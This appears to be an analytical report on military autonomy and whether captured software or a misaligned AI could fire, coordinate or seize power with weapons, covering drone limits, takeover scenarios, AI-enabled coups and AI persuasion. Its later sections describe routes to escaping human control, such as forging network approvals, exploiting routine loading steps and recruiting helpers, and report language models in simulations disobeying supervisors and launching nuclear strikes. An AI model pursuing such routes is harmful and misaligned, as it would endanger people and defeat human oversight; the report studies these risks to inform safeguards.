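Steckler finds that drone autonomy "still requires significant pilot involvement". His claim that all uncrewed systems need at least one human pilot fits the small attack drones he mostly discusses, but not a Shahed flying a preset route. Ukraine trained more than 50,000 drone pilots in 2025 and is still recruiting. Even drones that coordinate with each other in a swarm have at least one pilot. In January 2026 the head of The Fourth Law, who sells autonomy and so had little reason to play it down, called the state of swarming "overstated".

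Small drones can't carry much computing power. According to Steckler, the best object-detection programs perform about 30% worse on a drone's onboard computer than in the laboratory, and programs that can reason about what they see are far too slow for combat. Large aircraft have room for better computers and sensors, so he thinks good enough hardware will probably be ready soon for the YFQ-44A, an aircraft the arms company Anduril is developing to fly alongside crewed fighters.

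Steckler cites a July 2026 report that the Air Force had completed the first live-fire test in its Collaborative Combat Aircraft programme, using the YFQ-44A. The aircraft is still being tested, and the Air Force plans to operate such drones only in small numbers. In June, the House Armed Services Committee proposed cutting nearly $137 million from the programme's research budget, according to MeriTalk's *House Armed Services Committee Advances $1.15T Defense Bill After Marathon Markup*. Ground crews will presumably have to fuel and arm the YFQ-44A, as they do a Reaper.

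The Army has launched SkyFoundry, a project to make and buy millions of drones within two to three years. Steckler expects the technical limits to lead to many cheap drones flown by people and far fewer large autonomous ones. In that case, most new American drones would need people both to fly them and to handle them physically.

### Driving, sailing and launching

Driving is harder to automate than flying because the ground has more obstacles. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, has data from more than 500,000 hours of driving in the places where its cars operate, but it still employs people in the United States and the Philippines to advise cars that get stuck. No army has comparable data for a battlefield it hasn't fought on, and an enemy will try to fool the sensors. Steckler recalls that US Marines once got past an AI camera by hiding in cardboard boxes.

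A military launcher can need less autonomy than a driverless taxi, since it may only have to follow another vehicle or obey a remote driver. The Marines already use NMESIS, a missile truck with no cab, in this way. The Army wants to go further. On 1 October 2026, Acting Secretary Adam Telle ordered it to speed up the fielding of "autonomous fires", meaning artillery and missiles, along with autonomous combat vehicles and resupply boats, by fiscal year 2028 (October 2027 to September 2028), according to the National Law Review. The published summary doesn't include quantities or specific launchers, and the order doesn't show that the Army has bought anything.

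Resupply is at a similar stage in the United States. The House Armed Services Committee has asked the Army for more detail on its plans for autonomous delivery by air and by boat, according to a news item in Defense Daily's *House Appropriators Unveil $1.07 Trillion FY '27 Defense Bill*. The same page reports that Harbinger, a truck developer, has unveiled an uncrewed military vehicle, though that doesn't mean it has a buyer. Ukraine is well ahead. Its ground robots carried out more than 31,000 supply and evacuation missions in October.

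Uncrewed boats are already useful for some jobs. Defense One reported in June 2026 that a US Navy drone boat had rescued a helicopter crew from the sea, apparently for the first time. Larger uncrewed ships have nobody aboard to make repairs, a problem small boats can avoid by returning to port. Austin Gray, an executive at Blue Water Autonomy, gave the example of a seagull flying into a ship's air intake. On a crewed ship, sailors would clean out the intake, then inspect and repair the machinery. Gray also said that uncrewed ships are still worse than people at spotting whales and dolphins, because engineers have too little training data.

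Congress may also delay the use of uncrewed ships. A draft of the House defence policy bill would restrict the Navy's use of uncrewed surface vessels until the Navy decides how it will operate them, according to an item in Defense Daily's *Appropriators Offer Skepticism On $350B Defense Reconciliation Plan*.

Launching medium and large drones can also depend on catapults, which people have to repair or replace. An American defence company told Steckler that Ukraine has a limited number of these catapults and that they reliably break after about 20 launches. At that rate, a force that launched 100 drones a day by catapult would wear out five catapults a day (own arithmetic).

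### Loading, fuelling, arming and repair

Some machines have loaded weapons for decades. A T-72's autoloader works because the shells have standard shapes and sit in known positions, and the RCH 155 howitzer also programs its own fuzes. But soldiers still have to refill the racks, which means handling crates on uneven ground in all weather. The Navy's TRAM device moves heavy missile canisters to reload ships at sea, but sailors operate it.

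The Army's list for fiscal 2028 includes no robot that loads, fuels, arms or repairs weapons. One could be part of a larger programme, since Telle also ordered autonomous formations for sustainment (supply and maintenance). Steckler doesn't describe such a robot either, but he describes Ukrainian engineers spending hours making new AI software work on drones that may be handmade, 3D-printed or mass-produced. He writes that the arrangements for storing, tracking and moving large numbers of batteries in harsh conditions don't exist yet, and that every new type of drone adds to the work.

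People also fit the explosives to FPV drones, though a factory could fit a standard charge before delivery. That would remove a manual step at the front without requiring a robot, but it would make the drones more dangerous to transport and harder to adapt to different targets.

More autonomy might mean more support staff. Steckler writes that autonomy could reduce the number of operators per drone, which hasn't happened yet in Ukraine, but that larger fleets would need more engineers, maintainers and mission planners. He finds it hard to foresee the military soon doing without ordinary soldiers to monitor, maintain and deploy these systems.

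### Why is a mechanic harder to replace than a planner?

Computers beat people at chess long before a robot could tidy a kitchen. Researchers call this Moravec's paradox, after the roboticist Hans Moravec, who pointed out in the 1980s that it was easier to make machines match adults on intelligence tests than to make them match a one-year-old at seeing and moving.

A planning program can compare thousands of options in a simulation and discard the bad ones without harm. A robot that fits a fuze has to find the part, grip it without crushing it, sense whether the thread has caught and detect any slip. It must handle cold metal in mud and poor light, and it can't undo a mistake with a live shell. Programmers can train a planner on huge amounts of text and imagery, but few people have recorded the forces a soldier's fingers apply when he clears a jammed gun.

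Sean Lavelle, a US Navy engineering officer, applied the paradox to defence in an essay for the Modern War Institute at West Point. He argued that even an AI able to do anything a person can do with a laptop could not assemble parts or take measurements by itself. He expected factories, laboratories and test ranges to become the bottleneck as intelligence became plentiful. He also described general-purpose robots as clumsy at many tasks involved in building advanced weapons.

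Planning software has advanced quickly. Steckler cites an intelligence official who said that computer vision raised the number of targets US forces could process from fewer than 100 a day to 1,000, and that adding Claude, a language model made by the American company Anthropic, raised it to 5,000. In the first 38 days of the war with Iran, US forces struck about 340 targets a day. If the official's figure is right, the software could process targets about 15 times as fast as US forces struck them (own arithmetic). A shortage of people can't explain all of that gap, because commanders also reject many possible targets and missiles are scarce. Still, the gap suggests that finding targets is no longer the slowest part of an American air campaign.

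There is less evidence about robots themselves. Lavelle's essay, written in about early 2025, is mainly about factories and gives no measurements, so it is weak evidence about how well a robot could load a launcher in late 2026. Autoloaders show that a machine doesn't need dexterity if engineers can control the shape and position of everything it touches. Waymo shows that a physical task can be automated with enough data and good sensors, though still with some human help.

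Even so, the paradox seems to describe the present fairly well, because armed forces have automated targeting much faster than maintenance. It is a much less reliable guide to the next ten years, because it explains why general-purpose robotic hands are difficult to build, but an army may be able to redesign its weapons to need less manual work.

### A new command, with most of its money missing

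The Pentagon has reorganised quickly. In July 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the creation of a single manager for uncrewed systems who reports directly to senior leaders (Williams, 2026, *Under new management*). On 30 September he launched Project Agincourt, a one-year effort led by the manager's office to prepare a new Autonomous Warfare Command. The office is meant to stay small. It recommends how to divide money and people among the armed services, which still do most of the buying.

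Vincent reports that the command is supposed to reach "initial operational capability" by 1 October 2027. Project Agincourt had to issue instructions to the forces by 4 December 2026, consult Congress about the command's powers by the end of that month and nominate a commander by 7 January. For a headquarters, initial capability would normally mean having enough staff and authority to start work, so the command could meet the deadline without putting any more drones into service.

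President Trump can establish the command himself, as long as he notifies Congress within 60 days, according to the National Law Review. The Senate would have to confirm its four-star commander, and the independent buying powers that Hegseth wants may need a new law. The project's leaders say Hegseth can delegate powers he already has if Congress doesn't pass one.

Money is a bigger obstacle. The administration requested about $54 billion in fiscal 2027 for the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, which supports drone development and purchases. MeriTalk's *Senate Panel Seeks to Shift Nearly $69B in Defense Funding* lists $53.6 billion to expand drone production as part of a separate $350 billion defence package. The administration hoped to pass that package through reconciliation, a procedure that lets the Senate approve spending with a simple majority. UA.News' *US Senate subcommittee proposes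 $1.1 trillion for 2027 defense*, citing a Breaking Defense report, says the package was meant to pay for most of the group's work. Myers's (2026) *Funding, force-structure issues could hinder Hegseth’s new autonomous command* reports that the money to start the new command was also supposed to come from a reconciliation bill.

Defense Daily's *Trump Says $1.5 Trillion Defense Request ‘Cannot Be Cut’* reported that by early December that route appeared to have failed. Members of the president's party had doubted it from the start. House appropriators, who write the spending bills, called the plan "risky and uncoordinated" and offered the group $1 billion in the regular budget instead, according to MeriTalk's *House Panel Advances $1.1T FY 2027 Defense Spending Bill*. Senate appropriators offered an additional $3 billion, part of $6.2 billion for drones and defences against them, according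 to the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Defense, 2027*. The $1 billion and $3 billion are about 2% and 6% of the request (own arithmetic), though the word "additional" may mean that the Senate's total for the group is somewhat higher.

Congress has not enacted either sum. It had passed none of its regular spending bills when the fiscal year began on 1 October, according to The Vanguard USA's *Senate MilCon Bill Funds Full $28.6B Construction Request*, and the government was running on temporary funding that expired on 11 December.

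The annual defence policy bill, which authorises programmes but doesn't pay for them, was also unfinished. MeriTalk's *House Passes FY 2027 Defense Policy Bill, Sends NDAA to Senate* reported that the House passed its version on 22 July, eight days after a vote to begin debate in the Senate failed. Only the Senate committee's version would authorise a separate command for autonomous systems. Negotiators were still working on a final text in November, according to Defense Daily's *HASC Chair Rogers Casts Doubt On ‘Right To Repair’ Reform*.

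Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, said that without the reconciliation funds "we just won't be able to buy as much or move as fast". Defense Daily's *Pentagon May Make ‘Tradeoffs’ For Low-Cost Autonomous Tech Without Reconciliation Funds* reports that the Pentagon might then favour cheap autonomous weapons over more sophisticated ones. A smaller budget could still buy many drones.

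### How long do new systems take?

The Pentagon's record doesn't suggest that money alone would be enough. The Biden administration launched the Replicator Initiative in 2023 and promised several thousand autonomous systems within two years. By the August 2025 deadline, the initiative had delivered hundreds, according to Steckler, and most of them were a munition that costs about $100,000. The Navy ordered the MQ-8C Fire Scout, an uncrewed helicopter, in 2012 and flew it the next year, but did not clear it for operations until 2019 and decided in 2024 to get rid of it.

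LUCAS, the American copy of the Shahed, took less than a year to get from a $30 million contract to combat. It was a simple aircraft based on a design that already worked, and its maker may have had as few as 15 employees. On this evidence, the United States can field a basic one-way attack drone within a year, while a complex new aircraft may take most of a decade. A robot that handles live munitions around soldiers seems closer to the complex aircraft, because it would need a lot of safety testing. In 2025, the Pentagon cut the staff of its testing office by nearly 74%.

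Steckler sorts the causes of delay into eight barriers:

- technical problems
- a culture that resists change
- bureaucracy
- politics
- weak industry
- testing
- the difficulty of fitting new weapons into existing units
- human oversight of the use of force

Steckler describes the cultural barrier from his own experience. The Army spent about ten years trying to pair Apache helicopters with an ageing drone called the Shadow. Pilots found it a burden and some units deployed without it, but officers kept reporting success. Steckler's own squadron won an award partly for its commitment to the idea.

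### Would a major war speed this up?

Steckler thinks a total war against a rival such as China would reduce most but not all of these barriers. Political resistance would probably fade first, and paperwork soon after. Officers might keep using familiar weapons until they saw the consequences. Ukraine's experience supports part of his argument, since it cut its approval time for uncrewed systems from one or two years to as little as two weeks.

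He expects technical and industrial problems to last longer. A government can't create a missing battery factory just by ordering it, and American drones depend on Chinese batteries and rare earths. He also points out that rushing can cause losses. In the Second World War, the United States hurried the B-29 bomber into production before testing was finished, and engine trouble destroyed more of the aircraft than the enemy did.

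The claim is plausible, but he is asking whether a military would adopt autonomous drones. A military could adopt huge numbers of them and still load every one by hand. Ukraine has been fighting for its survival since 2022 with too few soldiers, yet it still relies mainly on drones with human pilots and engineers. A war would give the United States a strong reason to build robots for that work, but it would also let the government draft and train more people to do it, which would probably be faster.

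### China's advantage is in factories

Chinese companies make over 80% of the world's commercial drones and 90% of those sold in the United States, according to Steckler. China is also on course to control the market for the older chips that drones use in large numbers. The Chinese military is reportedly training soldiers in "counter-AI warfare", which includes corrupting an enemy's data and exploiting weaknesses in its software.

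These facts concern industrial capacity and training, and they don't establish how many uncrewed combat aircraft, warships or driverless launchers China has in service. Air show models and prototype test flights wouldn't establish that either. A country that dominates drone manufacturing could probably build up an uncrewed arsenal faster than the United States, but it would still need people to prepare the drones unless it designed them not to need that work.

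### Which change would raise the share most?

The share of weapons that can go from storage to target without human handling is zero. Better navigation or target recognition would not change that, because one manual step is enough to exclude a weapon.

New combat drones would also barely change the looser measure, which counts weapons that people have already prepared. If the United States added 500 drones like the YFQ-44A and had a tenth of them armed and in the air, the high estimate for the share of weapons that could fire on a software command would fall from 15.5% to 15.4% (own arithmetic), because most of the new drones would be on the ground and would still need crews to prepare them.

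The biggest change would probably come from moving the manual work to the factory. A manufacturer could fuel a missile or drone, fit its warhead, and seal it in a container that also launches it, like the canisters in a warship's launch cells. If an army then kept the loaded container on a fuelled driverless truck, nobody would have to touch the weapon between the depot and the target.

Parts of this combination exist or are on order. The NMESIS missile truck needs no driver on board, and the Army wants autonomous fires by fiscal 2028. The Senate Appropriations Committee has proposed $1.9 billion for new types of munition, including low-cost cruise missiles and "low-cost containerized munitions". The committee's summary doesn't describe the containers or how much preparation they would need.

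If the United States bought 10,000 such weapons and kept half of them ready to fire, the share of weapons that could respond to a software command would rise from 3–16% to 16–25%. If driverless trucks could also take that half from the depot to within range, the share that needs no physical handling by people would rise from zero to about 14%. If the same 10,000 weapons came in ordinary boxes, the share that could respond to a software command would fall to 2–11%, and the share that needs no handling would stay at zero. These are our own calculations, using the earlier count of 26,634 weapons.

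Armies have good reasons to hesitate about keeping weapons ready to launch. A fuelled weapon with its warhead fitted is dangerous to store and attractive to steal, and people would still have to inspect the containers and maintain the trucks. A designer could also deliberately keep one manual step, such as a pin that a soldier must pull before launch. That would add a few seconds per weapon and keep the share of weapons that can launch without manual work at zero.

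## What could captured software do without people, and could it get people to help?

Captured software could destroy some targets and disable many weapons without anyone's help. It might also frighten a government into a concession. It could not hold territory for long unless people helped. Some probably would at first, because soldiers usually obey orders that look genuine. Most of the evidence suggests that many would stop once they knew who was giving the orders, though this is less certain. A manual step such as pulling a safety pin therefore protects a weapon only if the person doing it can tell that something is wrong and is willing to refuse.

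### Four aims

*Destroying targets* takes little human work at the time of launch, because crews do most of it beforehand, such as loading the missiles in a warship's cells. By the earlier estimate, about 435 to 2,170 American weapons could attack something on command. Without the silo missiles, whose launch officers must act by hand, the range is 55 to 1,770. If each weapon hit one target, that would match four hours to five days of the American air campaign against Iran, which averaged about 340 targets a day (own arithmetic). The high figure is generous, since that war used up more than 1,000 Tomahawks.

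*Disabling forces* doesn't require people to load weapons or fuel aircraft. An F-16 adds nothing to a count of what software could fire, but it can't fly if its flight computer stops working. A towed howitzer is much harder to disable through software. Its crew can turn the handwheels and pull the cord after the network has failed, although someone would still have to tell them where the target is.

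On the morning Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, a cyberattack on the satellite company Viasat remotely disabled tens of thousands of modems, and Ukrainian forces lost some of their communications. Viasat shipped nearly 30,000 replacements, which people had to install. The Ukrainian army kept fighting in the meantime. Disabling a force mainly delays it, which helps a rival army that is ready to attack much more than an intruder who has no other troops.

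*Coercing a government* may take only one salvo, or none, because governments respond to what they expect to lose next. But a threat works only if the victim also expects the harm to stop when it gives in, as the economist Thomas Schelling argued in *Arms and Influence* (1966). An anonymous intruder who might lose control of the missiles tomorrow would struggle to promise that. Waiting also favours the government, since an unattended Patriot battery would probably run out of power within about a day and a destroyer within days. Governments can also withstand heavy attack. More than 13,000 American strikes led to a ceasefire with Iran that didn't last, and 1,770 weapons could hit at most about 14% as many targets (own arithmetic). Nuclear weapons would change this calculation, because a single warhead can destroy a city.

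*Holding territory* takes far more people than the other aims. Every day, someone has to guard buildings, search vehicles, detain people and repair whatever breaks. Even the armed Ukrainian robot that held an intersection for 45 days depended on a remote operator. A captor could attack anyone who entered an area, but only until the loaded missiles ran out.

The table summarises these judgements, which are this report's own.

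| Aim | Work people must have done already | Help needed after the order | How long it could last without help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Destroying targets | Loading, fuelling, positioning | None for readied weapons | Hours to days |
| Disabling forces | Connecting the weapons to a network | None | Until crews repair or bypass the systems |
| Coercing a government | The same as for destroying targets, unless a bluff works | None if the government gives in quickly | Probably days |
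| Holding territory | Building and deploying a large robot force | Constant supply, repair and guarding | Not possible with today's arsenals |

### Would an AI need human workers?

Alexey Turchin, who writes about threats to human survival, argues in *AI-kills-everyone scenarios require robotic infrastructure, but not necessarily nanotech* that an AI could not replace humanity without machines to do human work. An AI runs in a small number of data centres, which people could bomb, sabotage or disconnect. It also needs a constant supply of electricity, so it would soon stop running if it killed the people who run the power stations. It could build ordinary robots to take over their jobs, but people would notice the construction and attack before it was finished.

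Microscopic machines that copy themselves would solve this problem for the AI, but many people doubt that they are possible, so Turchin works out a scenario without them. The AI first gains power in one country, ruling through human figureheads. It then spends about a year building robots there, with chip factories as the hardest part, before it attacks everyone else. The year is a guess with no calculation behind it. It looks very short compared with the seven years the US Navy took to order, test and clear one uncrewed helicopter, though an AI that ran a country would need fewer approvals.

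Turchin doubts that a government would put an AI in charge of its nuclear weapons, because he considers nuclear forces too cautious and too afraid of hacking. In his scenario, the AI gets the weapons by taking over the country that owns them.

He also concedes that an AI could rule the world without robots by making people work for it. The limit he describes therefore applies only to an AI that wants to live without humans, and his argument leaves open how much an AI could do with them. The limit also wouldn't apply to an AI that didn't care about its own survival. A person who captured the software would have no reason to replace everyone, but would need other people's labour just as much.

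A more practical version of the argument, that nobody can build an army in secret, seems right but mostly doesn't apply to digital capture. A weapons factory needs land, permits, deliveries and skilled workers, some of whom would realise what they were making and tell the police. Moving to a remote island would mean building a port first. A captor avoids most of these problems by taking over weapons that a state has already built, bought and loaded, but it can't maintain or reload them.

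Difficulty might also affect whether an AI attempts a takeover. *A framework for thinking about AI power seeking* points out that many classic arguments about dangerous AI assume it could take over very easily and in many ways. Without that assumption, an AI has to weigh the possible gains against the risk of failing. Every crew whose cooperation it needed would add to that risk. Physical safeguards might therefore deter an attempt they could not have stopped, if the AI judged its chances sensibly.

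### Unplugging, unloading and walking away

The people beside a weapon can also act against whoever has captured it. They can shut down its generator, remove its ammunition or leave, and these responses take effect at very different speeds.

Cutting the power is the fastest way to stop the launches, but some missiles could be fired first. The destroyer in the earlier example could fire 96 missiles in an hour, or one every 37.5 seconds. It would have fired about three if its crew cut the power after two minutes, and 16 after ten minutes (own arithmetic). The crew would also have to realise that the launches were unauthorised, which would take longer in a war, when they might expect the ship to fire.

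Unloading is much slower, and for a warship it normally requires a crane in port. If everyone walked away, the weapons would keep working until the fuel ran out or something broke. Refusing to reload has no effect until the launcher is empty. So these last three responses would do little against someone who needed only one salvo, but they would seriously weaken someone who wanted to hold a city for a month.

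A government could also attack its own captured launchers. It would need only a few loyal crews with working weapons, and howitzers within range would be enough.

### How long would the limit last?

RAND, an American research organisation, warns that advanced AI and agile robots with powerful onboard computers could together create "a systemic vulnerability". If millions of such robots were in use, a software change might be enough to put them under a hostile AI's control. On this view, the shortage of robots protects people only until companies sell enough of them. RAND also expects the benefits of robots to outweigh the risks in most settings, and sees few ways to restrict them without hurting the economy.

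Robots cannot yet replace human loaders. In May 2026, the San Francisco company Foundation released a video of its humanlike Phantom robot loading a mortar. In *Killer robots are on the horizon*, Duncan (2026) writes that the robot "moves gingerly". A mortar is also about the easiest weapon to load, since on most models a soldier just drops the round down the tube, and the company chose what to film. Still, the video shows a general-purpose robot doing a loader's job, which goes beyond anything in the US Army's published plans for fiscal 2028.

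The price of robots may not be an obstacle for much longer. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) cites a rough estimate that a humanoid robot costs $18 an hour to run, including its purchase price, and that this could fall below $1 with mass production. At that price, five robots working around the clock could replace a Patriot reload crew for less than $120 a day (own arithmetic), if they were able to do the work.

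Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger now at the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, told the interviewer Rodriguez that people still control most drones remotely. He said it will take decades before war moves faster than people can think, though he expects competition to push armies in that direction. His estimate is more about decisions than about loading weapons. If software keeps taking over decisions first, people could spend a long time doing most of the physical work for weapons whose targets they did not choose.

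### Coups that need fewer soldiers

A ruler who wants to seize power illegally has always needed soldiers, and soldiers can refuse. In their Forethought report, Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar think AI could remove this check. In their view, coups are rare in established democracies because soldiers are loyal to democratic institutions and expect other soldiers to be too. Machines that fully replaced soldiers would not have this loyalty unless someone designed it into them.

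They describe several forms of this danger. Military AI might openly put one leader's orders above the law. It might be secretly loyal to someone outside the chain of command, such as the head of the company that built it. A small group might seize many weapons at once with hacking tools far better than anyone else's, or might secretly build its own army. Only the hacking route is clearly a digital capture; a president whose robots were designed to obey him, for example, would already control them.

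Forethought reported in April 2025 that armed forces are vulnerable to hacking, but that their systems are not yet autonomous or widespread enough for a hacker to stage a coup. That still looks right. The US Marines, for example, have only a few driverless missile launchers, which can't guard a parliament.

However, a coup takes far fewer troops than occupying a whole country. According to the report, a few battalions have been enough in the past when they could keep other forces from intervening. At 500 to 1,000 soldiers each, three battalions would be 1,500 to 3,000 people (own estimate). A coup therefore takes fewer soldiers than any other way of holding territory, because everyone else goes on doing their jobs. An army could also create the risk of a coup by automating only a small part of its force, if that part was near the capital and could fight on the ground.

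Forethought wants military AI to sometimes refuse a commander's illegal orders, even if a military leader insists that they are legal. Armies tend to want AI that obeys. Today's military AI follows instructions, and its human operators are responsible for obeying the law. NSPM-11, the White House memorandum from June 2026, requires AI that respects the chain of command, which the president heads. An AI that could overrule its commanders would also worry anyone who fears AI takeover more than a coup, since its refusals might be mistaken or hostile.

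Forethought's other proposals avoid some of this conflict. It recommends that governments buy military AI from several suppliers and prevent any one person from directing enough of it to stage a coup. Keeping manual steps would have a similar effect, because human loaders can refuse to take part without being programmed to interpret constitutional law. But soldiers have carried out many coups, so human crews don't guarantee protection against one.

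### Control that armies hand over themselves

An AI that was already part of the command system would not need to break into it. Khursheed and Turner argue in *Misaligned AIs could use killer robots to take over* (2026) that armed forces are themselves giving AI this kind of control.

*AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) describes command software that automatically assigns tasks to drones and suggests how soldiers should find and attack targets. Arms companies have partnered with leading AI developers, so the kinds of models that run chatbots will probably end up in these tools. A Pentagon plan to connect sensors and commanders across the armed services includes nuclear command and communications as one of its five lines of effort.

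Claude, a model made by the American company Anthropic, has reportedly helped plan strikes, assess intelligence and simulate battlefield situations. *Prospects Have Dimmed for Autonomous Weapons Guardrails*, from the Canadian think tank CIGI, also repeats reports that Claude was key to the January 2026 raid that seized Venezuela's leader, Nicolás Maduro. Anthropic refused to license its models for fully autonomous lethal weapons until they could reliably avoid firing on civilians or friendly soldiers. Its relationship with the Pentagon then broke down. Suppliers, like soldiers, can therefore refuse, although the customer may look for another supplier.

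If an officer approves a strike because captured planning software recommended it, the crew receives a genuine order. They have no false message to detect and no legal reason to disobey, so they would carry out all the manual steps that the software doesn't perform, such as loading missiles.

This would matter most if the software gave bad advice. Fujimoto and Benz cite an experiment in which researchers had five language models play national leaders in simulated crises. All five escalated the conflict, sometimes suddenly, though they chose peaceful actions more often than violent ones. In later simulations with 12 models, some disobeyed their supervisor's commands and launched nuclear strikes. A simulated crisis is a poor guide to what a model would do in a real headquarters, where officers can ignore its advice. The results are a stronger argument against letting the software act alone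 than against asking for its advice.

### Do soldiers obey false orders?

Soldiers have obeyed an impostor before. On 16 October 1906, Wilhelm Voigt, a shoemaker with a long criminal record, put on a Prussian captain's uniform and took command of about ten soldiers he met in Berlin. He took them by train to the nearby town of Köpenick, where they occupied the town hall and arrested the mayor. Voigt left with about 4,000 marks, and the police caught him ten days later.

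The soldiers were real, and apparently none refused. But this is one case, and it became famous because it was so unusual. Voigt also stood in front of them in uniform, which software can't do. He needed their help for only an afternoon and didn't ask them to kill anyone.

In a more recent case, the officers really were in the army. During the attempted coup in Turkey in July 2016, soldiers blocked bridges in Istanbul, and some conscripts later said their commanders had told them it was an exercise. They were facing prison, so they had a reason to say this. If they were telling the truth, a false explanation was enough to put armed men on the bridges for several hours. The coup had collapsed by the next day, after President Recep Tayyip Erdoğan appeared on television by video call and asked the public to resist.

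Experiments on nurses suggest when people are likely to obey. In 1966, the psychiatrist Charles Hofling and his colleagues reported an experiment in which a stranger posing as a doctor telephoned 22 nurses and ordered an excessive dose of an unfamiliar drug. Twenty-one were about to give it when an observer stopped them. In 1977, Steven Rank and Cardell Jacobson reported a similar experiment in which the nurses knew the drug and could talk to colleagues. Only two of 18 went along with the order. Both experiments were small, and hospitals differ from armies, but it seems plausible that soldiers would also be harder to fool about something they understood and could discuss.

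Manual steps are a limited safeguard because most of them look routine. A sailor who helps lower a missile into a launch cell usually doesn't know where it will go, and neither does the technician who fits a warhead to a drone or the driver who brings the fuel. An order to attack the capital would shock them, but an order to load and fuel would seem normal, particularly during a crisis. People would be most likely to object to the choice of target, but that decision is often sent over a network as an approval, which captured software might forge.

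Nuclear weapons are a partial exception, because moving a warhead out of storage is never routine and requires several units. Aircrews might also notice a strange target because they have to fly to it.

People can also catch equipment errors. In September 1983, Soviet early-warning satellites indicated that the United States had launched a handful of missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, correctly decided that it was a false alarm, partly because a real attack would have involved far more missiles. The Patriot soldiers who shot down a British Tornado in 2003 had only about a minute to decide, and they believed their equipment. Soldiers who don't have time to think probably can't provide much of a check.

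### Coups as a problem of coordination

In *Seizing Power* (2014), the political scientist Naunihal Singh treats a soldier's decision to join a coup as a coordination problem. Most officers want to avoid fighting fellow soldiers or ending up on the losing side, so each does what he expects the others to do. The plotters' main task is to make everyone believe the coup has already succeeded, which is why they so often head for the radio station. Singh found that coups led by the most senior officers succeed more often than those from lower ranks, which fits his theory because senior officers can better shape what everyone else expects.

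The Soviet coup of August 1991 shows what happens when that belief doesn't take hold. The plotters included the defence minister and the head of the KGB, and they put tanks on the streets of Moscow. But state television showed Boris Yeltsin standing on a tank and defying them, and members of an elite KGB unit balked at storming the parliament building. The coup failed within three days, although the plotters had far more firepower than their opponents.

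For someone trying to seize power, soldiers' indifference can be nearly as useful as their support. In June 2023, Yevgeny Prigozhin's Wagner mercenaries took over a Russian military headquarters in Rostov with little resistance and drove most of the way to Moscow before he called off the advance. Few Russian units joined him, but few tried hard to stop him.

Singh's account implies that whoever controls an army's networks controls much of what its units believe about each other, so the first hours after a digital capture could go badly for the army. But soldiers also talk to the people next to them, and many have their own phones. Once a trusted commander publicly announced that the network was compromised, each soldier would expect the others to ignore orders sent over it, and that shared expectation would work against the captor.

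A general who leads a coup can keep support after being identified, because some people may prefer him to the government, but an impostor has authority only as long as nobody finds out. An AI or a hacker who wanted people's help for more than a few hours or days would probably have to ask for it openly or find a real leader to act as the public face.

### How well can AI persuade people?

AI is better than expert humans at changing people's minds in text conversations, according to *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026). The paper's four experiments covered 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100 before and after chatting with an AI or a human persuader, without being told which.

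The human opponents included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who had researched the topics in advance and could win cash prizes. They shifted opinions by 8.3 points more than a chat on an unrelated topic did. The AI systems shifted opinions by a further 4.6 points. Eight hours of coaching, including practice against the AI, narrowed the gap but did not close it.

The AI's advantage seems to have come from volume. It wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers limited the AI to roughly human speed and length, it only tied with the coached debaters. False claims were about as persuasive as true ones, and participants mostly couldn't tell them apart.

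This makes the result less alarming when applied to a missile crew, because military orders are short and a crew under pressure won't read several hundred words of argument before every step. The AI might have more success persuading a bored technician who chats with it for weeks, but the researchers didn't test that.

The fourth experiment measured what people did. After talking to an AI or to one of 18 professional fundraisers, participants could give some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with an unrelated chat, the AI raised the average donation by 21 pence and the fundraisers raised it by 7 pence. The share of people who gave anything is more relevant to a weapon crew, because loading a missile is a yes-or-no choice. That share was only six percentage points higher with the AI than with the fundraisers, and giving a few pence to a children's charity is very different from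 committing mutiny.

The effects also faded. When Hackenburg and colleagues surveyed participants again in September 2026, five to ten months later, the AI's effect on opinions had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the humans' from 7.3 to 0.4, which was too small to distinguish from zero. The effect on donations was no longer detectable after about four and a half months. This fading wouldn't matter to someone who needed a crew's help for ten minutes, but running a country would require persuading people repeatedly, and the study doesn't establish whether repeated conversations would work.

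All the participants in these experiments were strangers to their persuaders and had chosen to take part in online surveys. Soldiers have officers and friends they already trust, who could argue against the AI. The experiments are evidence that AI can be very persuasive when someone agrees to a conversation, but they provide little evidence that it could talk a soldier into a serious crime.

### Fixed crews and willing helpers

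Most weapons need a team, which makes persuasion harder. A Patriot reload crew has five members. If each had a 90% chance of complying and they decided independently, all five would comply 59% of the time. If each had a 50% chance, it would be 3% (own arithmetic). But crew members influence each other. If the first four start work, the fifth will probably join in, and if the sergeant says the order is fake, everyone will probably stop. The captor of a large force could also try many crews, and even at 3%, about three in 100 would reload their launchers.

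The captor's odds look worse once one crew raises the alarm, because the warning affects everyone else's decision. This is a reason to give crews a way to reach their commanders that doesn't depend on the main network.

Others might help willingly because they share the captor's politics, want money, or think the captor will win. The broadest reply to the claim that an AI needs robots is that it could pay people to do the physical work. It would have plenty of copies to negotiate with them, since Forethought thinks AI companies could run millions or even billions of copies by 2030, if each copy used computing power as efficiently as a human brain.

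But hired help has to be in the right place. Someone on the other side of the world can rent a warehouse for an AI, but can't walk onto a naval base and load a destroyer. The ship's crew can, but they weren't chosen for their willingness to join a coup. If 1% of the US Army's 448,000 active-duty soldiers would help knowingly, that would be about 4,500 people, more than the few battalions that have sometimes been enough for a coup. But if they were scattered at random, the chance that a particular five-person crew consisted entirely of such people would be one in ten billion (own arithmetic, using an invented 1%). The captor would have to find them and bring them together without anyone else noticing, as human plotters have always had to do.
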